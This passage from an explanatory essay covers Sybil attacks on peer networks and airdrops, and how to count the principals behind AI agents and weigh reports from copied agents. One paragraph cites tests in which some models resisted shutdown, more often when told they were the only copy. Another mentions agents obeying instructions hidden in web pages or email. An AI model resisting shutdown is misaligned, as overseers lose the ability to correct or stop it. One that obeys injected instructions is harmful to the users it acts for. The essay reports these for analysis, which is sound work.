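Even with an exact count of the intruders, I2P's developers couldn't have said whether a one-third bound still held. But the effect was obvious, because one developer's success rate in building connections fell from 95% to 2%.

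The flood was easy to notice because all 15,000 routers reported the same software version, but it was harder to keep out. The bots were real devices in people's homes, and limiting the number of identities per address does little against those. On 8 February a user saw a second wave, about half the size of the first, that reported a different version, so a rule blocking the first version would have missed it. In a release note that day, idk (2026) announced a first round of countermeasures, with more to follow. Three days later, according to James, I2P was still running at about half its normal capacity.

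### How many suspects are honest

Suppose a network has 10,000 identities, of which 2% are Sybils, and a detector flags 90% of the Sybils and 1% of the honest identities. It flags 180 of the 200 Sybils and 98 of the 9,800 honest identities. So 98 of the 278 flagged identities, or about 35%, are honest.

In general, if Sybils make up a share b of identities and the detector flags a share d of Sybils and a share f of honest members, the honest share of suspects is

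f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

| Sybils among 10,000 identities | Sybils flagged | Honest members flagged | Honest share of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |

When a network's admission process keeps out more false identities, a larger share of the detector's accusations are false. Repeating the test also raises the chance that an honest member is accused. If each honest member has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged every month, and the errors are independent, about 11% of them are flagged at least once in a year.

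### Filtering wallets before a giveaway

Cryptocurrency projects often give free tokens to past users, and some people use hundreds of wallets to collect extra shares. LayerZero, whose software passes messages between blockchains, tried to filter them out in May 2024. Almost 6 million wallets had used it, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero tells sybil farmers to out themselves or face airdrop exclusion*. The filter had three stages:

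1. Owners of Sybils had 14 days to report themselves. In return they could keep 15% of their tokens.
2. LayerZero published its own list of Sybils, who would get nothing.
3. Anyone could then report further Sybils and receive 10% of the tokens those wallets would have got.

The first stage gave owners of Sybil addresses a reason to confess only if they thought LayerZero had at least an 85% chance of catching them. ForkLog (2024) reports that owners disclosed about 100,000 addresses.

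For the second stage, LayerZero initially flagged over 2 million addresses, a third of the total. It then tightened its criteria to avoid flagging real users and cut the list to 803,093, according to crypto.news' *LayerZero spots 800k sybil addresses airdrop scheme*. Each of the roughly 1.2 million addresses it dropped was either an honest user's or a Sybil that the stricter criteria missed, and the published numbers don't show how many there were of each. LayerZero also called the list preliminary and said it might remove more addresses, so 803,093 isn't a final count of the wallets that lost their tokens.

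LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, had promised, "If you are a real user doing real things, you should be fine", according to Unchained. Any filter with false positives will break that promise for some users, and paying for accusations makes it harder to keep. Pellegrino temporarily stopped accepting reports and proposed requiring a bond of 0.02 ETH, then about $60, for each one, according to ForkLog. The bond would deter fewer bad reports than it seems. A report had to name at least 20 addresses. If each was due $100 in tokens, a successful report would earn the hunter $200, so a report with a 24% chance of success would be worth filing even if the hunter lost the whole bond when it was rejected. Users could appeal, and Pellegrino asked for data on false reports.

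Appeals don't reveal the true error rate of Sybil detection. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* uses data from a giveaway by the exchange Binance, in which a suspected address counted as a confirmed Sybil if its owner lost an appeal or never made one. By that rule, 23,240 of 193,701 addresses were Sybils. Some honest owners probably never noticed the accusation or didn't think the tokens were worth an appeal, and a detector trained on these labels will learn to flag people like them.

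Mistakes can also spread from one project to another. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) criticises projects that disqualified addresses by copying a list of Sybils from an earlier giveaway by Hop Protocol, although some of the evidence against those addresses was inconclusive.

### Why detection gives no bound

Suppose the detector from the example catches 90% of Sybils, and the network expels everyone it flags. An attacker who faces 9,800 honest members now needs 48,510 Sybils to make up a third of the remaining members, up from 4,900 without the detector. As with recruiting more honest members, this tenfold increase helps only if creating each Sybil takes money or another limited resource.

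The 90% was also measured on past Sybils, and attackers change their methods. The "redirect" attacker came back twice after Tor blocked its relays. Attackers can also use a detector against the network it protects. In May 2024 I2P (2024) switched off the parts of its Sybil detector that compared internet addresses, because attackers were exploiting them to get honest routers banned and to make an attack stronger and longer.

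AI agents make false identities easier to hide. Sybilhunter relies on operators running many relays in the same way because it is convenient. Giving 900 relays different names, settings and restart times is tedious for a person, but an agent could do it at little expense, and could also give each false account its own habits and writing style. Renting machines in many networks still costs money, so where identities are hosted and who pays for them should remain better clues than how they behave.

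False positives may also become more common. If thousands of people use the same agent software, their agents will behave alike, and a detector that looks for similar behaviour may flag them as one person's Sybils.

### What to do about suspects

When a third of the detector's suspects may be honest, it makes more sense to check them than to expel them all. In the example, staff would review 278 identities instead of 10,000. Tor's staff first try to resolve the problem with the relay's operator, unless the relay is plainly malicious. If that fails, they recommend removal, and a majority of the directory authorities must agree. Immediate removal is reasonable for relays caught attacking users, such as an exit relay that rewrites Bitcoin addresses.

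Operators can also reduce a suspect's influence without expelling it. The directory authorities can bar a relay from the first and last positions on a route but let it carry traffic in the middle. Tor also never puts two relays from the same large block of addresses on one route. This limits an attacker who rents all their machines in one place and puts little burden on honest relay operators. KAX17 got around this kind of rule by spreading its relays over more than 50 networks.

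Making newcomers wait before they get a sensitive role gives staff time to react. Most of the AmazonEC2 relays qualified as hidden-service directories after 24 hours, and Tor later raised the waiting time to 96 hours. The LizardNSA relays would have made up almost half of these directories, but Tor began rejecting them after ten hours, before they qualified. Patient attackers can still wait until they qualify, as the attackers in 2014 did.

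When new identities flood in, the network can require more work from everyone who joins, as Ergo does with harder puzzles. The operator then doesn't have to decide who is a Sybil, and honest newcomers do a bit more work instead of risking a ban. This works less well against a botnet like Kimwolf, because the owners of the hijacked devices pay for the electricity.

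## Counting the parties behind AI agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suddenly became popular in late January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote on each other's posts, and the site reported having 1.5 million agents. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes finding the site's database open to anyone on the internet. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

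Ownership may have been much more uneven than this average suggests. One security researcher reported using an agent to register about 500,000 accounts. If these were among the 1.5 million, one person held a third of all accounts, enough to break a one-third fault bound. This would have been easy, because Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could create accounts. It also had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

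Counting owners instead of agents would have given limited protection. Moltbook's records identified owners by their email addresses and X accounts. An attacker who added 8,500 false owners would have controlled a third of the total. Verifying that many X accounts by text message would have cost $850, at the Cambridge researchers' average price of $0.10 each.

### What copying changes

Making a false identity argue convincingly or do useful work used to take a person's time, but with AI agents it takes only computing time. A new instance (one running copy of an agent) can join a debate, do paid work and start building a track record within seconds.

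Running many copies of an agent is also a normal way to use it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions that the model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. A detector that looks for groups of similar identities would flag everyone who uses this feature.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that anyone with a model's files or an agent's access key can copy them, and no cryptographic test distinguishes the copy from the original. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose including a hash of the model in each agent's identity, but they note that all agents built from the same release share this hash. An attacker can also make one model look like thousands by changing its weights slightly, because each change produces a new hash.

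Sometimes many agents share a single identity. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared access keys. Counting keys would then undercount the agents, and anyone who steals a key can act as all the agents that share it.

### Instances, models, operators or principals

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent spawns seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's home because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

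A system could count votes by instance, model, operator (the company that runs the agent's software) or principal. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is accountable for it. The table shows the result of each count in four difficult cases.

| Case | Instances | Models | Operators | Principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's agent spawns seventeen copies | 18 | 1, shared with all other users of the model | 1, shared with the operator's other customers | 1 |
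| Two departments of a firm each run an agent | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| An attacker hijacks a user's agent | as many as the attacker starts | 1 | 1 | 1, in the victim's name |
| Nobody can trace an agent's owner | 1 | 1 | 1, if anyone knows where it runs | unknown |

Counting instances fails in the first case, since the user could just as easily have started 1,700 copies. Counting models or operators treats strangers as one party. If a million people use the same model, they would have one vote between them, while a company that trains its own model would have a vote to itself. (The number of different models matters for another reason, which is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.)

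Principals are the best unit for a fault bound, because the bound is meant to limit how many independent parties can attack. But the rules must define what counts as a principal. In an industry association whose members are firms, two departments of one firm answer to the same management and should share one vote. In a vote within the firm, each department can be a principal. If the rules leave this undefined, firms will choose whichever interpretation gives them more votes.

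A hijacked agent still counts as its owner's, so the owner becomes a Byzantine principal without having done anything wrong. Counting principals limits the damage, because someone who hijacks one user's agent gets one vote no matter how many copies they start. It doesn't help if the attacker can hijack every user's agent. Moltbook's database contained the access tokens of all its agents, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone with a valid token could act on an agent's behalf. An attacker with the database could have cast the votes of all 17,000 owners.

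Agents without a traceable owner can't each have a vote, or attackers would hide who owns theirs to gain extra votes. A system can exclude these agents or treat them all as belonging to a single principal. Either rule is hard on honest people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### The map from identities to principals

Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, describes ownership with a function π that assigns each identity i to its principal π(i). The identities of a principal p form a set C_p. If w(i) is the weight of identity i's vote, the principal's influence is

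W_p = Σ w(i), summed over all i in C_p.

To resist Sybils, a system has to ensure that W_p doesn't rise when p splits into more identities. If every identity has a weight of 1, W_p is simply the number of identities, so the system fails. Two rules work:

- Every principal has one vote, which its identities share equally, so w(i) = 1 / |C_π(i)|. If a principal has 18 agents, each has a weight of 1/18. This requires knowing which identities belong together.
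- Each identity's weight is proportional to the amount of a scarce resource it holds, as in proof of stake. Nobody then needs to know π.

Compromises between these rules also require the map. Suppose a community limits the influence of the rich by making each identity's weight the square root of its coins. A principal with 100 coins has a weight of 10 if it uses one agent, but 100 if it splits the coins evenly among 100 agents. In general, if an identity with r coins has weight f(r), splitting gains nothing only if f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a + b) for all amounts a and b. Merging gains nothing only if the opposite inequality holds, so only proportional weights prevent gains from both.

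Nag studied a market that ignores which principal controls each identity and sets prices based on the bundles of goods each identity reports wanting. If demand responds smoothly, a principal who controls a share α of the identities can change prices by at most a constant times α, and its gain from misreporting has a similar limit. A principal therefore gains almost nothing by misreporting if every principal's share shrinks towards zero as the market grows. But if one principal keeps, say, 10% of the identities and has some profitable way to misreport, its gain doesn't disappear however large the market gets.

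Small differences matter more with votes. Under a one-third bound, a principal whose share of the votes rises from 33% to 34% becomes able to block every decision alone.

Nag also proved that an allocation can be fair between identities but unfair between principals. For example, if ten agents share ten computers equally, a principal who owns six of the agents gets six computers.

### A thousand agents with forty principals

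Suppose a network has 1,000 agents that belong to 40 principals. One principal, Eve, runs 600 of the agents, and the other 39 run the remaining 400. Eve is Byzantine and the other principals are honest.

| | Counting agents | Counting principals |
|---|---|---|
| Eve's share of the votes | 60% | 2.5% |
| Byzantine votes needed to reach one third | 200, against 400 honest ones | 20, against 39 honest ones |
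| What Eve still needs | nothing | 19 more principals |

If the network counts agents, Eve can already block every decision. If she started another 200 copies, she would have 800 of 1,200 votes, a two-thirds quorum, and could decide everything alone.

If the network counts principals, running more copies of her agent doesn't help Eve. She has to bring in 19 other principals, which gives her side 20 of 59, just over a third. If she wins over existing members instead, she needs only 13 besides herself, because 14 of the original 40 are enough. Ordinary faults reduce the number of newcomers she needs. If the agents of three honest principals malfunction, 36 honest principals still have working agents, and Eve needs 14 newcomers instead of 19.

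The network can rely on these numbers only if it knows who the principals are and Eve can't invent any.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems in identifying agents. Thin identity means tying each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one.

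Thin identity is enough for counting votes, because it provides the map π. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law also needs thick identity, because principals can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They compare this to an employee committing murder. It may sometimes be right to punish the employer, but the law would be absurd if it could never punish the employee. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead argue that binding agents to human or organisational principals is the only workable approach for now, since AI has no legal status of its own.

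This disagreement also affects the fault bound. The term Byzantine covers accidents as well as malice, so it applies to a well-meaning principal whose agent lies to other agents. A designer who expects three hostile principals out of 40, and another five who can't control their agents, should plan for eight faulty principals. That is still within the bound of 13, but it leaves room for only five more, compared with ten if only the hostile principals are counted.

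It is also unclear when copies act as one agent. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, in which some models resisted being shut down, and did so more often if the prompt said that the computer held the only copy of the model. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat their copies as part of themselves. The evidence is thin, since the prompt may change a model's behaviour for other reasons. A fault bound should assume the worst case, in which all the agents of a Byzantine principal work together.

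### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues' solution to both problems is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. AI agents run it, but humans own it, and a public register lists the owners. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued. It works as follows:

1. The owner registers the A-corp and gives its private key to an AI manager.
2. The manager can issue limited permissions to other agents. One copy may only look at network settings, while another may spend up to $100.
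3. An agent shows its permission whenever it acts for the A-corp, and the other side checks it against the public register.
4. If an agent with a valid permission causes harm, the A-corp is liable, no matter which copy did it.

This gives thin identity directly, because every valid action can be traced to an owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. The managers need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly lose their assets and disappear. This is plausible, but nobody has tried it.

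The A-corp must also pay for each new copy's computing time, which Arbel and colleagues expect to discourage needless copying. That cost is a weak defence in a vote, since a copy only has to run long enough to cast its ballot. A network should therefore give each A-corp one vote, however many agents it runs.

Eve might then set up more A-corps. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital requirements make this costly, and that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has nothing to gain from doing so, and Eve needs only 19. The network therefore has to count owners instead of A-corps, and trace ownership through every layer. Delaware and Wyoming let people form limited liability companies without naming the owners in the public filing. If such companies could own A-corps, Eve could use 19 of them to conceal her ownership. Arbel and colleagues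 would require identifiable human owners, which would prevent this if the authorities enforced the requirement.

Disclosure doesn't stop Eve from paying 19 real people to own A-corps in their own names. How much they charge depends on what they have to lose. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability because it encourages people to register. Owners then normally risk only what they have put into the company, so front people also charge less. Courts can hold owners personally liable for fraud or for leaving a company without enough money, but a front person with no assets has little to fear from that. A minimum deposit of $10,000 per A-corp would force Eve to raise $190,000, which she would lose only if somebody proved the fraud.

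### Who would register

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to insist on dealing with registered A-corps, but don't think voluntary registration will be enough. Accident victims can't choose which agent harms them. Dishonest agents can present false papers, some customers prefer anonymous partners, and others would rather not ask who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents that take significant actions to be registered, and to require businesses to check that they are.

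A network that counts votes is in a better position, because it can turn away unregistered agents without any new law. But honest principals may not bother to register. If only ten of the 39 register, Eve needs five votes instead of 20, so four front people are enough.

A legal requirement would also take time. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. Until that changes, it may be unclear who is responsible for an agent's actions, even if everybody knows who started it.

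### Linking agents without naming their owner

To give each principal one vote, a network needs to know which agents have the same owner, but not the owner's name. BAID, a system by Lin and colleagues, works this way. Owners use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are real people, get a record on a blockchain, and link each of their agents to it. Anyone can then look up two agents linked to the same record and see that they share an owner. For the count to be accurate, the issuer must also make sure that nobody gets a second record.

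BAID also identifies each agent by a hash of its program, and the agent has to prove that it is running that program. The agent checks its owner's biometric data before it accepts commands. These checks make it harder to replace a trusted program or hijack an agent. They don't help if the approved program follows harmful instructions hidden in a web page or email.

Public links between agents that share an owner put the owner's privacy at risk. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions reveal more than a list of visited websites would. If anyone can see which agents share an owner and one of them reveals the owner's name, everything the others have done in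 public can be traced to that owner.

Personhood credentials, which give their holder a different pseudonym on every service, can reduce this problem. All of Ann's agents would show a forum the same pseudonym, so the forum would count them as one party. The forum could still link everything Ann's agents do there.

### Delegation and the state of standards

A principal also needs a way to show what an agent may do on their behalf. With authenticated delegation, Ann signs a permission for her agent, which can pass on part of it to a sub-agent. Each step should narrow the permission. If Ann has one vote in a ballot, all her agents can read and argue about the proposals, but only one can cast the vote.

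OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, handles a single delegation from a user to an agent well. An OAuth extension issues tokens that name the user and the agent separately, so a service can see who is acting and for whom. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for longer chains. If Ann's agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, a service can't reliably trace the third agent back to Ann. It may then count that agent as a separate party or refuse it.

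SPIFFE, the most mature of the standards examined, gives each running program a short-lived certificate, so a company can tell which of its own programs is calling. But thousands of copies of one agent can each get a certificate, so counting certificates means counting instances rather than the parties behind them. A draft that combines SPIFFE with OAuth would also tie each agent to its owner, but in April 2026 its security section was still a placeholder.

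Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Web 4.0* that only two of 13 Ethereum standards made specifically for AI agents were final. One of the proposals, ERC-8004, sets up registers of agents' identities and reputations. These registers make agents easier to find, but the number of entries doesn't show how many principals there are unless someone checks who is behind each entry.

By the end of 2026, standards groups were still discussing what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan reports that the question came up repeatedly at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Two of its working groups discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one instance of it, and another session covered how to trace delegation between agents. In August, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent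 Systems* had listed identity standards among the missing infrastructure. It noted that no central authority controls agents on the open internet, so a single organisation can't set identity standards for everyone.

### How the older defences carry over

Proof of work works for agents without changes, since it doesn't matter who solves a puzzle. Eve's 600 agents would have no more influence than one agent with the same hardware. But an honest user with one agent on a laptop would have almost none, and every puzzle takes computing power or money away from the agents' real work. A network could instead test how many agents each party can run by giving all the agents a difficult task at the same moment. This satisfies Douceur's condition of simultaneous testing, but Eve could rent extra servers for an hour.

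Stake also works much as before. An agent can hold a key and lock up money, and the threat of losing that deposit gives the principal a reason to supervise the agent. However, principals may lose deposits over actions they neither ordered nor could have prevented, while someone who hijacks an agent risks only the victim's money. And if each principal is supposed to have one vote, stake gives the wrong result for agents, as it does for people.

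Personhood credentials have to stay with the principal. If an agent had its own, anyone who copied the agent would copy the credential too. The network also needs a separate rule for organisations, because a firm with 10,000 employees could otherwise borrow 10,000 credentials. Agents also make rented credentials more useful. A buyer who rents 1,000 credentials no longer needs 1,000 people to write posts, because agents can argue all day, each in its own style.

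Vouching depends on an honest person's trust being hard to win, and agents can make it much easier to win. Under SybilLimit, false identities reach a third of a network with a million honest members once the attacker has 50,000 links to honest people. An attacker with 1,000 agents needs only 50 links per agent. If honest principals let their own agents accept new contacts, the attacker's agents could earn these links by being helpful for a few weeks. A network can avoid this by letting only principals vouch, and only for other principals they know in person.

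## Weighing the answers of copied agents

If fewer than a third of the principals are Byzantine, a good protocol ensures that the honest ones settle on the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, even if nobody cheats, if their agents all read the same false article or make the same mistake. This problem is separate from who controls the agents. Eve's 600 agents could report 600 different observations even though they have one owner, while the agents of 39 unrelated owners may all be repeating one newspaper.

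### Repeating one source

Much of what agents read is copied. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared owners or syndication. They then showed language models false claims about invented people. Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For Llama 3.2, acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose less with copies, but it already accepted 64% of the claims after a single report.

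Honest agents can also spread one participant's lie. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of a story in which people move an object, so the agents had to pool their observations to work out where it ended up. Most of the group found the right place in 72.5% of runs when everyone was honest, but in 14.2% when a key witness lied, even though the liar's vote was not counted. One liar in five is well within a one-third bound. The false testimony kept spreading after the liar had left the discussion.

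### Sharing mistakes

Agents with different sources can still err together if they run on similar models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how the sentences in 1,000 pairs relate, with each pair already labelled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced less than one such pair on average. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with over 99.9% for independent voters of the same quality.

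A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their mistakes are more similar.

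### Epistemic Sybils

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds nothing to what a group already knows. The definition is

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

Here Θ is the unknown truth, R is all the reports received so far, and Z is the new report. The quantity I measures how much somebody who already knows R can learn about Θ from Z. If it is zero, a perfect reasoner who has read R won't change their beliefs about Θ after reading Z. It is zero for an exact copy of an earlier report, and also for a translation or summary, unless its author adds knowledge of their own, as a language model might from its training. It doesn't matter who owns the agent that wrote the report.

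Ideally, a group would ignore epistemic Sybils and give full weight to independent confirmation. Bara proved that no rule can always do both if it sees only the reports. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, every report is right 70% of the time, and two agents both report yes:

- If one agent copied the other, the probability of yes is 70%.
- If the agents erred independently, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%.

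The rule receives the same two reports in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise is 77.2%, which is off by 7.2 percentage points in each case. Longer reports may contain hints of copying, but independent witnesses can use similar wording and a copier can rephrase.

### What repeated readings add

A second report from the same source isn't always worthless. Ten agents who read one long document can correct each other's slips, but not the document's own errors. Suppose a memo's revenue figure is typically off by σ = 50, and each agent's reading adds an independent error of typically ν = 70. The average of m readings then has an error variance of

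σ² + ν²/m.

One reading is typically off by 86 and the average of 32 readings by 52, but averaging more readings can't bring the error below 50. Agents that run on the same model tend to misread in the same way. If their reading errors have a correlation of γ, the variance of their average can't fall below σ² + γν². With γ = 0.72, the typical error of the average can't fall below 78.

The same result can be stated as a number of independent reports. If the errors of any two reports have a correlation of ρ, then m reports are worth

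m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. With 32 reports and ρ = 0.7, this is 32 / (1 + 0.7 × 31) = 32 / 22.7, or about 1.4.

| Correlation ρ | Value of 4 reports | Value of 32 reports | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so under the formula they count as 2.2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, which counted as about 2.6 votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding another prompt.

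The formula is exact if the errors are normally distributed with the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. For yes-or-no reports it is an approximation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact value of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36. The formula matches the exact value only when the correlation is 0 or 1.

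### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small Anthropic model, which read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one segment's revenue in full, a second segment's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The agent had to work out the total. Bara then combined the agents' estimates into an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

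When Bara treated all reports as independent, the interval contained the truth for 94.0% of companies with one report, but for only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. The interval kept narrowing, while the typical error of the average fell only from 96 to 87. When Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of independent memos, coverage rose from 40.0% with one memo to 92.7% with 16. The overconfidence therefore came from the lack of independent sources, not from the number of reports.

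Accounting for which reports shared a memo kept coverage between 85% and 94%, which was still too low because the calculation assumed independent reading errors. Bara used separate data to estimate the correlation between these errors at about 0.72, and allowing for it brought coverage to 94–95% for any number of reports. This correlation, γ, excludes the memo's own error, which all its readers share. Including that error gives the ρ used in the discount, about 0.81, so 32 reports count as about 1.2 independent reports.

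Bara also tested a method that groups similar reports and counts each group once. Each of 200 companies had four reports, based on either one memo or four. A program reworded the agents' explanations to be similar or different without changing their estimates. Different wording increased the average number of groups by 1.43. Using four memos instead of one increased it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity threshold, the method either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs of reports from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

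These figures come from one small model and one kind of document, and the replacement wording was deliberately artificial, so the correlation and error rates could be quite different elsewhere. Bara added the correction for correlated errors only after the simpler calculation had failed. The experiment also didn't include agents that lie about their sources or pass reports along a chain. The overconfidence is a more general result, since it follows from counting one error as many independent ones.

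### Ignoring near-copies

Voting theorists have a similar test for elections. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) explains that a voting rule passes if removing one of several near-identical candidates doesn't change the chances of any candidate outside that group. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) apply the idea to posts in a news feed. Suppose a feed has ten different posts and an attacker adds 90 copies of one of them. If all posts have equal weight, the copied message gets 91% of the total. If the original and its copies share the weight of a single post, the message stays at 10%. Similarity is a matter of degree, so Berriaud and colleagues average the weights over many similarity thresholds. The attacker's gain then depends on how much the copies differ but not on how many there are.

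This method, called clone-robust weighting, works only as well as its measure of similarity. Metales and colleagues found that a standard detector recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten. They built another detector that checks whether a report names any new people, places or organisations. It detected most of the rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source. When they grouped reports using both detectors and showed phi4 one report per group, its acceptance of copied lies fell from around 60% to 9%, but only to 34% if the rewrites contained invented details.

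Clone-robust weighting is a good way to stop one message from filling a feed. It is less suitable for judging whether a claim is true, because it also discounts independent witnesses who happen to write alike.

### Modelling the dependence

To use the discount, a group has to estimate ρ from past questions with known answers, and the next question may differ from those. Wu (2026) suggests in *Split the Labor* that sources with a common origin be put into blocks and the discount applied within each block, but hasn't tested this.

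Wu also points out a flaw in rules that accept a claim after a fixed number of confirmations. Suppose one claim in five is true, and agents independently confirm 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If two of three agents confirm a claim, it has a 39% chance of being true. If only two of six do, the chance is 0.1%. Someone who can start more copies could therefore keep asking until enough of them agree, so the group should also count the agents that didn't confirm.

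Counting each source once is simpler but can waste evidence. Shao and colleagues told several models exactly how reliable and how dependent a set of reports was. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost perfect probabilities. Both also followed an instruction to use only the first report from each source, and their answers were then typically off by 21 percentage points when the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports, so the instruction made its answers more accurate when reports were fully dependent and less accurate when they were independent.

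In a further test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, and Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. The best models can do the calculation, but they need information about how the reports depend on each other.

More sophisticated weighting can't make up for missing evidence. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

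### Recording where evidence came from

Agents can also attach a record of their original sources to each report. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes counting two claims as independent only if both have acceptable recorded origins and share none of them. A reworded report then doesn't count as independent of the original, provided the record is accurate.

Agents don't always make good use of such records. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models several web pages that all traced back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 of 100 cases. It still did so in 22 of 30 cases when shown which page cited which, but never when told that the origin was weak. When an earlier model had wrongly recorded the sources as independent, later models followed its record and presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases,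 compared with none of 236 when the record was correct.

Signatures can protect such a record from later changes, but they can't show that it is true or complete. If independent reports count for more, agents have a reason to leave out a source they share. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models give extra weight to a claimed source even if nobody has authenticated it, so anyone who can write the text can get that weight. Even a complete and honest record can't prove independence, because two agents may have learned the same mistake in training, or two surveys may have questioned the same people.

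An attacker can also invent sources. If ten websites each publish a different fabricated interview, an accurate record lists ten separate origins. Metales and colleagues have no solution for outlets that coordinate on a lie without copying each other. To judge how much such sources add, a group has to know how many parties are behind them, so it needs to limit false sources with the same costs, credentials or trust relations that limit false voters.
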